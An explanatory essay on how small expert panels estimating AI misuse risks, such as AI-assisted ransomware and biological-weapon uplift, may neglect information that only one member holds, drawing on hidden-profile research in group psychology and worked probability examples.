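# Do Expert Workshops on AI Risk Surface Unshared Information or Bury It?

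## How expert judgement enters AI risk assessment

AI risk assessment means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm, and how much. Assessors can count past cases of common harms. They have no past cases of the gravest harms, such as an epidemic started with an AI system's help, so they ask experts. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities with reasons.

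The panels that give these judgements are often small. Since 1985, psychologists have studied the tendency of small groups to discuss what all members already know and neglect what only one member knows. This happens even in a hidden profile, a situation where the group can find the right answer only by pooling its members' separate facts. A panel on AI risk that did this could leave its best evidence out of its estimate. How the organisers run the panel may affect whether this happens.

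### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Much of what developers know about a system's dangers comes from testing it for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable mass harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. A good score shows that the system can do the tasks, but not who would misuse it, against whom, past what defences or with how much damage. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as outputs.

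Some more direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without an AI system. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have access to such a system. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that these studies are expensive, and that each covers only one model, so the next model soon makes its result obsolete. They also judge reports of real incidents too scarce to support much quantitative analysis.

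In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for shortcomings in the tests. They warn that relying on it too heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. They also note that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to start from.

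If an expert's estimate rests on the tests and incidents that the expert happens to know about, it matters that experts do not all know about the same ones. Participants in the workshop complained that test results are under-reported and that developers publicise their successes but not their failures. Two equally able specialists in the same workshop can therefore be relying on quite different evidence.

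### One estimate, from benchmark to dollars

It helps to follow a single number. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them a capable criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The expected harm per year is a product of four factors:

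number of groups × attempts per group × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The modellers first filled in the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They assumed ten groups, 200 attempts each and about $0.8 million of damage per success, most of it the cost of recovery and the rest ransom. To get the probability, they split the attack into steps and estimated the chance of each one, given success so far. Leaving out two preparatory steps that they treated as certain, the calculation is:

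0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

The 0.60 is the chance of getting in. The other factors cover running hostile code, gaining administrator rights, exploring the network, spreading through it, collecting data, keeping remote control, taking the data out and encrypting what remains. So about 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, and the total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or roughly $102 million a year.

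The modellers found counts of known software flaws and surveys of how small companies defend themselves, but no figure for how often an attempt to exploit such a flaw works. They settled on 0.60 as the most likely value, with a range from 0.25 to 0.90. Because the factors are multiplied together, the final estimate changes in proportion to this value. With every other factor held fixed, 0.25 gives about $43 million a year and 0.90 gives about $153 million.

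A specialist then reviewed the figures. To test whether this kind of review catches errors, Murray and colleagues on the SaferAI team once falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the set to a reviewer. He objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but it suggests that he was judging the numbers rather than approving them automatically.

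To account for AI in the break-in step, the modellers chose BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities that an AI system has to detect, exploit or patch. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, picked five and asked the same question about each: if this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, and the attackers have full use of that system, how likely is the step to succeed? The answers form a curve from benchmark performance to probability of success, so anyone with a new system's score can read off a probability.

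The team prompted language models to answer as security specialists. For the best systems of October 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, these simulated experts' most likely value for the break-in step was about 66 per cent. For a system that could solve the hardest of the five tasks, it was about 77 per cent. If only this value changed, expected harm would rise to about $113 million in the first case and $130 million in the second, though in the full model the other factors change too. Nine human specialists judged the same scenario, and their answers implied a much larger increase in total harm, so the choice of whom to ask matters.

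In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked human experts a question of this kind about one step of a different attack, the creation of malware by a cybercrime group. Given a starting figure of 25 per cent without AI, the experts estimated 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve even the benchmark's hardest tasks. In a multiplicative model, the last range would make expected harm 1.6 to 2.6 times as high through this step alone. The experts' estimates diverged widely.

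Some of that divergence is unsurprising, because benchmark tasks can be only loosely related to the steps in a crime. The ransomware model, for example, includes the chance that the victim pays. The modellers tied this to a benchmark with cryptography puzzles, reasoning that better encryption might give the criminals more leverage, but they conceded that neither of their benchmarks suits ransom negotiations. An expert estimating that chance has to rely almost entirely on knowledge from outside the benchmark.

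Murray and colleagues themselves raise a fair objection to dividing attacks into such small steps. An expert who judges a broad outcome can draw on implicit knowledge of many routes to it, whereas narrow questions force the modeller to pick some routes and miss others. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so that their combined numbers correspond to no coherent attack. But small steps are easier to estimate, and they show where attackers tend to fail. They also make scattered evidence easier to place and trace. A test result about break-ins, for example, clearly belongs in a model's break-in step. An expert asked only for total annual damage might use the same result, but nobody could identify its effect on the answer afterwards.

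A bare percentage does not reveal what an expert knows, so organisers also collect rationales, the written reasons for an estimate. In the ransomware study, one specialist gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the value without AI, and the modellers suspected that this person had ignored the starting figure. In the pilot, the team dropped two experts' answers after conversations confirmed that they had misread the question. The number alone does not show whether an outlying estimate is a mistake of this kind or comes from the one person who knows something the others don't.

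### Four ways to run a panel

The main procedures differ in who sees what, and when.

In a facilitated discussion, experts talk openly while a leader manages turns and topics. They don't have to commit to a view before it starts, and everyone hears each contribution as it is made. If only one expert knows a fact and doesn't mention it, the others won't learn it from the discussion.

In the nominal group technique, members write down their ideas alone, report them in turn, and only then discuss them. At the end, they vote on or rate the ideas in private. Each member therefore gets to share ideas before being much influenced by the others' opinions.

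Delphi replaces the meeting with repeated anonymous questionnaires. After each round, the experts see a summary of the panel's answers and may revise their own. They learn from one another only what the organiser puts into that summary.

In independent elicitation, experts see the organiser's materials but nothing from each other, and a formula such as a mean or median combines their answers. An expert's private knowledge can therefore change their own estimate but not anyone else's.

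Real panels mix these methods. SaferAI's workshops used the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately before and after a discussion that is not aimed at consensus. Its users call it a modified Delphi, although the experts meet and talk, so readers cannot rely on a study's label to know what its panel members saw.

### Who convenes panels, and what the rules ask for

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques they thought AI companies could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Delphi was one of three they "strongly recommended". They liked that it combines different viewpoints, looks to the future, can produce numbers and lets people take part remotely and anonymously. They also said borrowed techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

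Research institutes have since convened panels of very different sizes. SaferAI's had fewer than a dozen members. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of these risks, they put the chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, at 10 per cent or more within five years if current trends continue. The study reports the panel's judgements directly as its findings, without a chain of attack steps in between, so readers are less able to trace any one piece of evidence to the result.

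AI developers meet the same problem in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues describe how companies currently set capability thresholds, assign safeguards to each one and test whether a model has crossed any of them. But many thresholds are qualitative. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. Deciding whether test results amount to meaningful uplift requires expert judgement, whether or not the company runs a formal elicitation to get it.

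Government bodies convene experts too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants, a precedent that SaferAI's researchers cite. The European Commission has brought together a taskforce of companies that signed its AI code of practice. The digital-policy project CADE reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that participants at the taskforce's third meeting considered combining companies' forecasts of future capabilities into one industry view.

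The code in question is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers of the most advanced models can choose to rely on it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security mentions outside expertise in several places:

- Signatories recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives" of civil society, academia and other groups in understanding a model's effects.
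- When they list the risks that a model might pose, they take into account relevant information from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts.
- They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. These estimates may be probability distributions and may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts. They must come with justifications, including assumptions and uncertainties.

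An encyclopaedia article on the code, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also lists expert consultation among the sources for risk analysis. None of these provisions specifies how to question the experts or what each should see before giving a number. The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues observe that it doesn't define the phrase and that the field has no consensus on what it means. The demand for justifications is probably the most useful part here, since an expert's written reasons can reveal a fact that only that expert knew, if the expert includes it.

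Suppose nine specialists are judging the break-in step of the ransomware model for a new AI system. All nine know the system's public benchmark scores. One of them also works for a testing laboratory, and last month she watched the system break into eleven of twelve replicas of a small company's network. Nobody else on the panel has seen that result. She estimates 90 per cent, while the other eight estimate 60.

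If she doesn't share the result, the mean of the nine estimates is about 63 per cent, which puts expected harm at $108 million a year with the other factors unchanged. The median is still 60 per cent, which keeps expected harm at $102 million. If she tells the others and convinces them, the figures are 90 per cent and $153 million. They might instead find a flaw in the test and stay at 60 per cent, but the panel would then have a reason for its estimate that others can check. Which of these happens, and could someone reading the panel's report a year later tell?

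## What a hidden profile is, and what it is not

Unshared information is a fact that only one member of a group knows before the group meets, such as the test result that only the laboratory specialist had seen. The benchmark scores are shared information because all nine specialists knew them before the meeting. The psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985) drew this distinction in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, the experiment that started research on the problem. To keep things simple, they left out facts that several but not all members know.

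Whether a fact counts as shared depends on who is on the panel. A published paper is unshared information if only one panelist has read it, and a company secret is shared information if all the panelists work for the company.

A hidden profile is a distribution of facts in which each member's own facts favour a wrong answer but the pooled facts favour the right one. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) credits the name to a 1988 paper by Stasser. By its definition, the shared facts point to one answer, while the unshared facts and the full set point to another, which is correct. No member can find the correct answer from what they know alone.

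The definition is easy to write in symbols, here adapted from Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Let S be the shared facts, Uᵢ the facts that only member i holds, and f the rule that turns a set of facts into a choice. If o* is the correct option and the group has N members, a hidden profile requires:

f(S ∪ Uᵢ) ≠ o* for every member i, and f(S ∪ U₁ ∪ … ∪ U_N) = o*

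Li and colleagues' own formula is looser and requires only that at least one member start out wrong. The panel of nine has unshared information but no hidden profile in the strict sense, because its laboratory specialist already estimates 90 per cent. Suppose instead that one specialist knew the system could get into company networks, another knew it could avoid detection once inside, and a third knew that criminals had a copy without safeguards. Each might see little cause for alarm, and then nobody would have a reason to argue that the risk was high.

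### Seven facts for A and four for B

Stasser and Titus explained the idea with an example in which three people, X, Y and Z, must choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A (a1 to a7) and four favour B (b1 to b4), and all eleven are equally convincing. Anyone who knew them all would choose A. In both distributions below, all three people know all four facts for B, and the only difference is who knows which facts for A.

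| Distribution | X's facts for A | Y's facts for A | Z's facts for A | Each person's count | Pooled count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly biased | a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 | a1, a2, a3, a4, a6 | a1, a2, a3, a4, a7 | 5 for A, 4 for B | 7 for A, 4 for B |
| Severely biased | a1, a2, a3 | a1, a4, a5 | a1, a6, a7 | 3 for A, 4 for B | 7 for A, 4 for B |

With the mild bias, each person leans towards A before anyone speaks. Discussion could make them more confident, but a vote without it would give the same result. The severe bias creates a hidden profile, where each person starts out preferring B and the group would vote unanimously for the wrong option.

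The three can escape it without telling each other everything. If each mentions just one of their two unshared facts, everyone will know five facts for A and four for B. But if they discuss only a1 and the four facts for B, nobody will learn anything.

Unshared facts do not always make a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus also described an unbiased distribution, in which each person knows three facts for A and two for B. Most of the facts are unshared, but each person's facts favor the same option as the full set. A panel like this could ignore many of its unshared facts and still choose correctly, although it would probably be less confident than it should be.

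Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean the option that the group's combined facts support, which could still be wrong given facts that nobody in the group has. The same limit applies to a panel on AI risk, whose members can pool the evidence they already hold but not the results of a test that nobody has run.

### The 1985 experiment

To see what real groups would do, Stasser and Titus recruited 228 psychology students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four acted as a political caucus and chose among three invented candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate, on matters such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory rules. Separate raters had judged beforehand which facts were desirable and important in a candidate. By their ratings, A had eight strengths, four weaknesses and four neutral facts. B and C each had four strengths, four weaknesses and eight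 neutral facts.

In the shared condition, every student read all the facts. In the other two conditions, each student read ten facts about each candidate, eight that the whole group had and two that nobody else in the group had. Together, the four members of each group still had all the facts.

The researchers chose which facts to split so as to hide A's advantage. In the consensus condition, each student saw only two of A's eight strengths but all four of A's weaknesses. Each student also saw all four of B's strengths but only one of B's four weaknesses. The conflict condition hid A's strengths in the same way, but two members' sheets favoured B and the other two favoured C.

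The instructions warned the students that group members might have different information. After reading their sheets, the students privately recorded a preference, gave the sheets back and wrote down all the facts they could remember. They then discussed the candidates as a group and chose one. Afterwards they privately recorded their preferences again and repeated the memory task.

| Condition | Groups that reached a decision | Students preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A | Students preferring A after discussion |
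|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts shared | 18 | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Facts split, consensus | 21 | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Facts split, conflict | 17 | 21% | 12% | 17% |

When the facts were split among members, 7 of 38 groups (18 per cent) chose A. In the consensus condition, support for B among individual students rose after discussion, from 61 to 75 per cent. All seven groups that chose A had at least two members who already favoured it before the discussion, so these groups may not have discovered A's merits by pooling facts.

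Stasser and Titus expected the conflict condition to do better, because people who disagree might search harder for reasons. It did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The memory task gives some idea of what the groups discussed. Most students with split facts had read few of the winning candidate's weaknesses, so if their group had pooled its facts, they should have remembered more of them afterwards. Their recall of those weaknesses did not rise significantly, but their recall of the winner's strengths did, and the whole group had already read most of those. Among students who had read everything, the only significant change was that they remembered fewer of the winner's weaknesses. Memory is an indirect measure of discussion, because a student can hear a fact and forget it, but the group decisions are also consistent with groups failing to pool their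 facts. Stasser and Titus had predicted this pattern. They expected sampling bias, the tendency of discussion to draw more on shared than unshared information, and a tilt towards facts that fit members' existing preferences.

A third of the fully informed students preferred B or C before discussion. They had all the facts but weighed the candidates differently from the raters. Without fully informed groups for comparison, ordinary differences in judgement like these would look like a failure to share information.

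Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) sums up a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups talked substantially more about shared than unshared information, and that they solved hidden profiles far less often than groups in which every member had all the facts.

Recent results from Li and colleagues are a little more encouraging. They put 96 people recruited online into groups of four. In one of their three tasks, village leaders have to choose an evacuation route. One leader knows that the water level in the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, which together rule out the bridge. Another pair of facts, about a supply truck and a fire, rules out the tunnel to East Town, leaving North Hill.

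Only 12.5 per cent of participants with split facts chose correctly before talking. After a 15-minute chat, 38.5 per cent did, compared with 60.4 per cent of people who had all the facts from the start. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap. The task also differs from the 1985 one because a fact's importance can depend on other facts, which matters for experts. In the 1985 task, a strength of candidate A counts in A's favour whatever else the group knows. In this task, the position of a supply truck seems trivial until somebody mentions the fire, so the person who knows about the truck may see no reason to bring it up.

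### Four experts and a 90 per cent risk

A hidden profile can also arise when a group gives probabilities, as panels on AI risk usually do, instead of choosing an option. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) gave each group a puzzle in which a leader questions three followers, who hold different clues, and then divides 100 per cent among five options. In their illustration, the clues rule out three options and leave the other two equally likely, so the right answer is 50 per cent for each. A typical weak leader gave 28 per cent to one option and 18 per cent to each of the others. Someone who had learned nothing would give each option 20 per cent. A group that fails to pool its evidence may therefore give a vague answer rather than an obviously wrong one.

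Now suppose that four experts are judging whether a new AI model gives serious uplift to people trying to make a biological weapon. The evidence they all know puts the odds at 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10 per cent. Each expert also has one private finding, such as the result of an unpublished trial with novices. Each finding is three times as likely to turn up if the model gives serious uplift as it is if the model doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each one therefore triples the odds:

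- **One expert alone:** (1/9) × 3 = 1/3, or odds of 1 to 3, which is 25 per cent.
- **All four findings together:** (1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, which is 90 per cent.

If the developer has promised extra safeguards whenever serious uplift is more likely than not, this is a hidden profile. Each expert would say the safeguards are unnecessary, while the pooled evidence strongly favours them. Averaging the four estimates doesn't help, because the average of four 25s is 25.

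| Findings mentioned in discussion | Odds | Probability that the discussed evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

If two experts mention their findings and two don't, the evidence discussed supports only 50 per cent. Each silent expert also knows their own findings, so they should privately estimate 75 per cent. Someone reading only the minutes couldn't work out why the silent experts' estimates were higher.

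*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that language models had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Those capabilities together raised the odds about fivefold, so a single finding that triples the odds would be strong evidence.

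The multiplication also assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the model gives serious uplift, so learning one finding would not change how likely the others are. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes several tests for a disease. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who treats the results as independent evidence will become too confident.

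Experts' findings can overlap in the same way. Suppose all four experts have heard about the same trial, each from a different colleague, and each believes nobody else knows. They have only one finding between them, so the pooled answer is 25 per cent. With two separate trials, each known to two experts, it is 50 per cent. Findings can also overlap partly, for example if the experts ran different trials but used the same flawed scoring method. If each finding after the first multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the answer would be about 53 per cent. In an example from *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the best combined forecast is 2/3 when the forecasters' information overlaps heavily and 4/5 when it overlaps little.

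Overlap is a realistic worry for AI risk. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent and that modellers can rarely justify this. For instance, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so testing both abilities provides less information than it would if they were unrelated.

If four experts each estimate 25 per cent, their pooled answer could be 25 per cent, 90 per cent or something in between. To know which, the panel has to find out what each expert based their estimate on.

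### When the experts disagree for other reasons

People often disagree because they have different information or because they interpret the same information differently. *BASIS* (2026) makes this point about Li and colleagues' tasks. Hidden-profile experiments vary who knows which facts, so they apply most directly to disagreements that come from unshared facts. We can learn less from them about other disagreements, which are likely to be common on a panel on AI risk.

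Two experts might read the same result differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted the laboratory steps needed to produce a virus. Of the 77 who could use language models, 4 completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. One expert might conclude that the models of mid-2025 gave no real help. Another might reply that too few people finished in either group to tell. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative success rate ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large drop and more than a doubling. Both experts already have these numbers, so exchanging them would not settle the disagreement.

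The case would be different if only one of them had read the laboratory trial. The other might know only *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. That expert would have good reason to give a higher estimate, and might lower it on hearing about the trial. Their disagreement would then come at least partly from unshared information, so the experiments would apply.

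In practice, the two kinds of disagreement can be hard to separate. The nine specialists in the ransomware study all saw the same benchmark tasks, but as the tasks got harder, they disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that this partly reflects real uncertainty about what success on hard tasks implies for real attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters and experts about a laboratory trial that was still under way, including how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk. Organisers can use such answers to see how each person would interpret a result before anyone knows what it is.

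Some hidden-profile research does examine how people interpret facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people individual information about job candidates, then had them read a record of a discussion that included every fact. The participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. Someone who has already formed a view may therefore hear the decisive fact and give it too little weight.

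Other disagreements are about values. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, ties catastrophic risk to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Two experts could agree that a model has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to such an event each year. One might want to withhold the model, while the other might think its benefits to medicine justify the risk. More facts about the model may not change either view. The 1985 experiment does not address such disagreements, because its designers used raters' judgements to settle in advance what counted as a strength. On a panel, a vague question can make a difference in values look like a dispute about evidence. An expert who says that a model gives "meaningful uplift" may simply count a smaller improvement as "meaningful" than others do. Asking for the probability of a precisely defined outcome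 avoids much of this confusion.

Tacit skill is know-how that people can use but can't fully put into words. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the need to learn such skills by working with pathogens as one barrier that has kept the chances of misuse low. A virologist who has rescued hundreds of failing cell cultures might expect novices to fail even with excellent written advice, but be unable to list all the signs she looks for. If nobody else on the panel has her knowledge, it resembles unshared information. But in the 1985 experiment, each fact was a short written item that any student could repeat to the others, so the experiment doesn't show how well groups pass on skills that are hard to describe.

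The virologist can still state part of her experience as facts, such as how many of her trainees fail at a given step. Test designers try to do something similar. The Virology Capabilities Test, which 57 virologists helped develop, has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Everyone on a panel can read a score on it, but a good score does not prove that a novice could do the work by hand.

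Finally, a dissenting opinion may have no new evidence behind it. Suppose eight panel members estimate a 10 per cent chance of serious uplift and the ninth estimates 60 per cent. When the others ask why, she cites the benchmark results they have all seen and a general distrust of AI companies. She may be right, but she has not told the panel about any evidence it lacked. If the others raised their estimates as though she had, they would be counting the shared evidence twice.

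Her dissent could still be useful. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about four job candidates. When all three members began with the same wrong preference, the group hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even if nobody initially preferred the right candidate, and better still if somebody did. This was mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. The 1985 conflict condition had shown no such benefit, but the researchers point out that its split sheets had only partly produced the intended disagreement. A dissenter with no evidence of her own may therefore prompt others to mention theirs.

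Her numbers alone can be hard to distinguish from those of someone with a real discovery. The modellers in the ransomware study checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges of uncertainty. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. They treat a high correlation as a sign of sensible behaviour among people with equal access to information. The specialist who watched a system break into eleven of twelve replica networks has information the others lack, so she has good reason to be confident in an estimate far from the average, but she would look overconfident on this measure.

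## Why discussion neglects what only one person knows

The laboratory specialist's test result can fail to affect the panel's estimate in two ways. She might never mention it, or she might mention it and the other eight might give it too little weight. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) presents a model that separates errors in discussing information from errors in processing it. Either activity can be too shallow or too one-sided. Getting everyone to speak up therefore doesn't ensure that the panel will give her result enough weight.

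### The chance that anyone mentions a fact

Shared facts would come up more often even in a group with no preference for them, because more people can mention them. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) explain in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that an unshared fact stays out of the discussion if the one person who knows it forgets it or sees no reason to mention it, whereas this would have to happen to every member for a shared fact to stay out.

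Suppose that each member mentions any given fact they know with probability p, independently of the others. Each member then fails to mention it with probability 1 − p, and all n members fail to mention a shared fact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance that a shared fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance that an unshared fact comes up = p

If p is 0.3 and the group has four members, a shared fact has about a 76 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), and an unshared fact has a 30 per cent chance.

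| Unshared fact (p) | Shared fact, 3 members | Shared fact, 4 members | Shared fact, 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 34% | 61% |
| 30% | 66% | 76% | 96% |
| 60% | 94% | 97% | over 99% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The gap grows with the size of the group because each new member might mention the shared facts but can't mention anyone else's private ones. With p at 0.3, the gap is 36 percentage points for three members and 66 points for nine. On the panel of nine, the public benchmark scores would almost certainly come up, but the specialist's test probably would not.

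A higher p reduces the relative advantage of shared facts. In a group of four, a shared fact is 3.4 times as likely to come up as an unshared one when p is 0.1, but only 1.1 times as likely when p is 0.9. The gap in percentage points, however, widens to a maximum of 47 when p is about 0.37, then shrinks to 10 when p is 0.9.

The same formula applies to a fact that only some members know, with n as the number who know it. If the specialist tells one colleague about her test before the meeting, the chance that somebody mentions it rises from 30 to 51 per cent. Telling a second colleague raises it to 66 per cent.

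A hidden profile makes matters worse because the group often needs several unshared facts. Recall the four experts who each had a private finding that tripled the odds of serious uplift towards a biological weapon. The evidence discussed would put that risk above 50 per cent only if at least three of them mentioned their findings. With p at 0.3, the chance of this is:

4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.08

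It would be 48 per cent with p at 0.6 and 95 per cent with p at 0.9. Moderate reluctance or forgetfulness in each person can therefore make the group very likely to fail.

Experiments fit the formula fairly well. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which the bias towards shared facts was weaker when groups had less information to handle, as expected if people forget a smaller share when they have less to remember. According to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups (eight members rather than three, for instance) have typically talked for longer and spent more of their discussion on shared facts. They have not necessarily covered more of the unshared facts.

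But the formula assumes that people are equally likely to mention each thing they know. A specialist who realises that nobody else has seen her result may be especially keen to describe it, but the village leader who knew about the supply truck had no obvious reason to mention it. The formula is best read as a baseline for how large a gap could arise from chance alone.

### Shared facts come first and come back

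The advantage of shared facts shrinks as a discussion goes on. James Larson and his colleagues found that groups mention more of their unshared facts later, according to Greitemeyer and colleagues' summary of the experiments. If members try not to repeat what others have said, they gradually run out of shared facts and have mostly unshared ones left.

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, each student with split facts had eight shared and two unshared facts about a candidate. If the first speaker picks a fact at random, it has an 80 per cent chance of being shared. Once the group has mentioned six of the shared facts, a speaker who hasn't mentioned either of her unshared facts has two of each kind left, so the chance of a shared fact falls to 50 per cent. A group that stops early will therefore lose more of its unshared facts than its shared ones.

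When everyone in a group supports the same option, the group has good reason to stop early, because further facts seem pointless. In a hidden profile, members agree easily because the facts each of them holds favor the same wrong option.

Groups also repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones, so new facts may not come to dominate even a long discussion. Memory is part of the explanation. *Recalling shared vs. unshared information mentioned during group discussion* (Larson and Harmon, 2007) reports an experiment in which students in groups of four took turns describing information about a decision. They had read everything they described themselves, but only half of what they heard from others. Afterwards, they remembered what they had heard better if they had also read it. Listeners may therefore forget an unshared fact that somebody mentions once, leaving the person who originally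 knew it as the only one likely to bring it up again.

Repetition could also affect the decision itself. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for repetition, so an argument they hear three times counts for more than it should. If eight panelists keep mentioning the same benchmark score, the case for a low estimate may seem stronger even though nobody has added evidence.

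Group members may also favour shared information for social reasons. They tend to rate each other as more capable when they discuss things they all know, so a speaker gains some respect by saying what the others can confirm. Leaders, recognised experts and others whom the group already considers capable need this respect less, and they mention more unshared facts. Lower-status members may wait until they have gained some respect. On a risk panel, a junior researcher could be holding back an unfamiliar test result while the group is making up its mind.

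### Bargaining over first opinions

A fact that only one person knows may not influence the group even when it is mentioned, partly because no one else can confirm it. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) review earlier experiments in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* and report that people judge information to be more accurate and relevant when they learn that others in the group also have it.

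This is sensible if the others have checked the information independently. But if nine specialists have all read the same benchmark report, their agreement about what it contains doesn't make the benchmark any better. Nobody else can vouch for the specialist's unpublished test, and some caution about it is reasonable, since she could have misunderstood what she saw. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the lack of confirmation as evidence against her.

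An experiment with numerical judgements suggests that groups may make very little use of what they hear. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, gave three-person groups short descriptions of students and asked them to judge the students' course grades, first individually and then by consensus. Facts that all three members had read influenced the group's judgement more than facts that only one had read, a pattern known as the common knowledge effect.

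Once Gigone and Hastie controlled for members' individual judgements, the number of members who had read a fact made no further difference to the group's judgement. The facts seemed to affect the group through the opinions members had formed before they met. The groups were no more accurate than the average of their members' judgements, and the members were unaware of the effect.

An idealised group that simply averages its members' first judgements would behave in this way. Suppose that a fact raises the judgement of anyone who knows it by d points, and that k of the n members know it before the meeting. The group's judgement then rises by:

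d × k / n

In a group of three, a fact has three times as much influence if everyone knows it beforehand as if only one person does. On the panel of nine, the replica test raised one specialist's estimate from 60 to 90 per cent, so it raises the mean by 30/9, or 3.3 points. If the panel behaves like Gigone and Hastie's groups, a meeting won't change that increase much, even if she describes the test in detail.

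Groups can end up near the average by bargaining. According to Greitemeyer and colleagues, group members often use a discussion to announce and negotiate their preferences, and they mainly mention facts that support their own side. In a hidden profile, the right answer has few or no supporters at the start, so negotiation is unlikely to reach it. The same can happen with numbers. Someone at 90 per cent and someone at 60 might settle on 70 because it seems fair, without working out whether the evidence supports it.

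Sharing preferences at the start of a discussion can encourage this neglect. An article from the British Psychological Society describes experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which groups were much less likely to find the best candidate if members began by telling each other whom they preferred. Members who knew each other's preferences paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards. Mojzisch said that 90 per cent of group discussions begin with members sharing their preferences.

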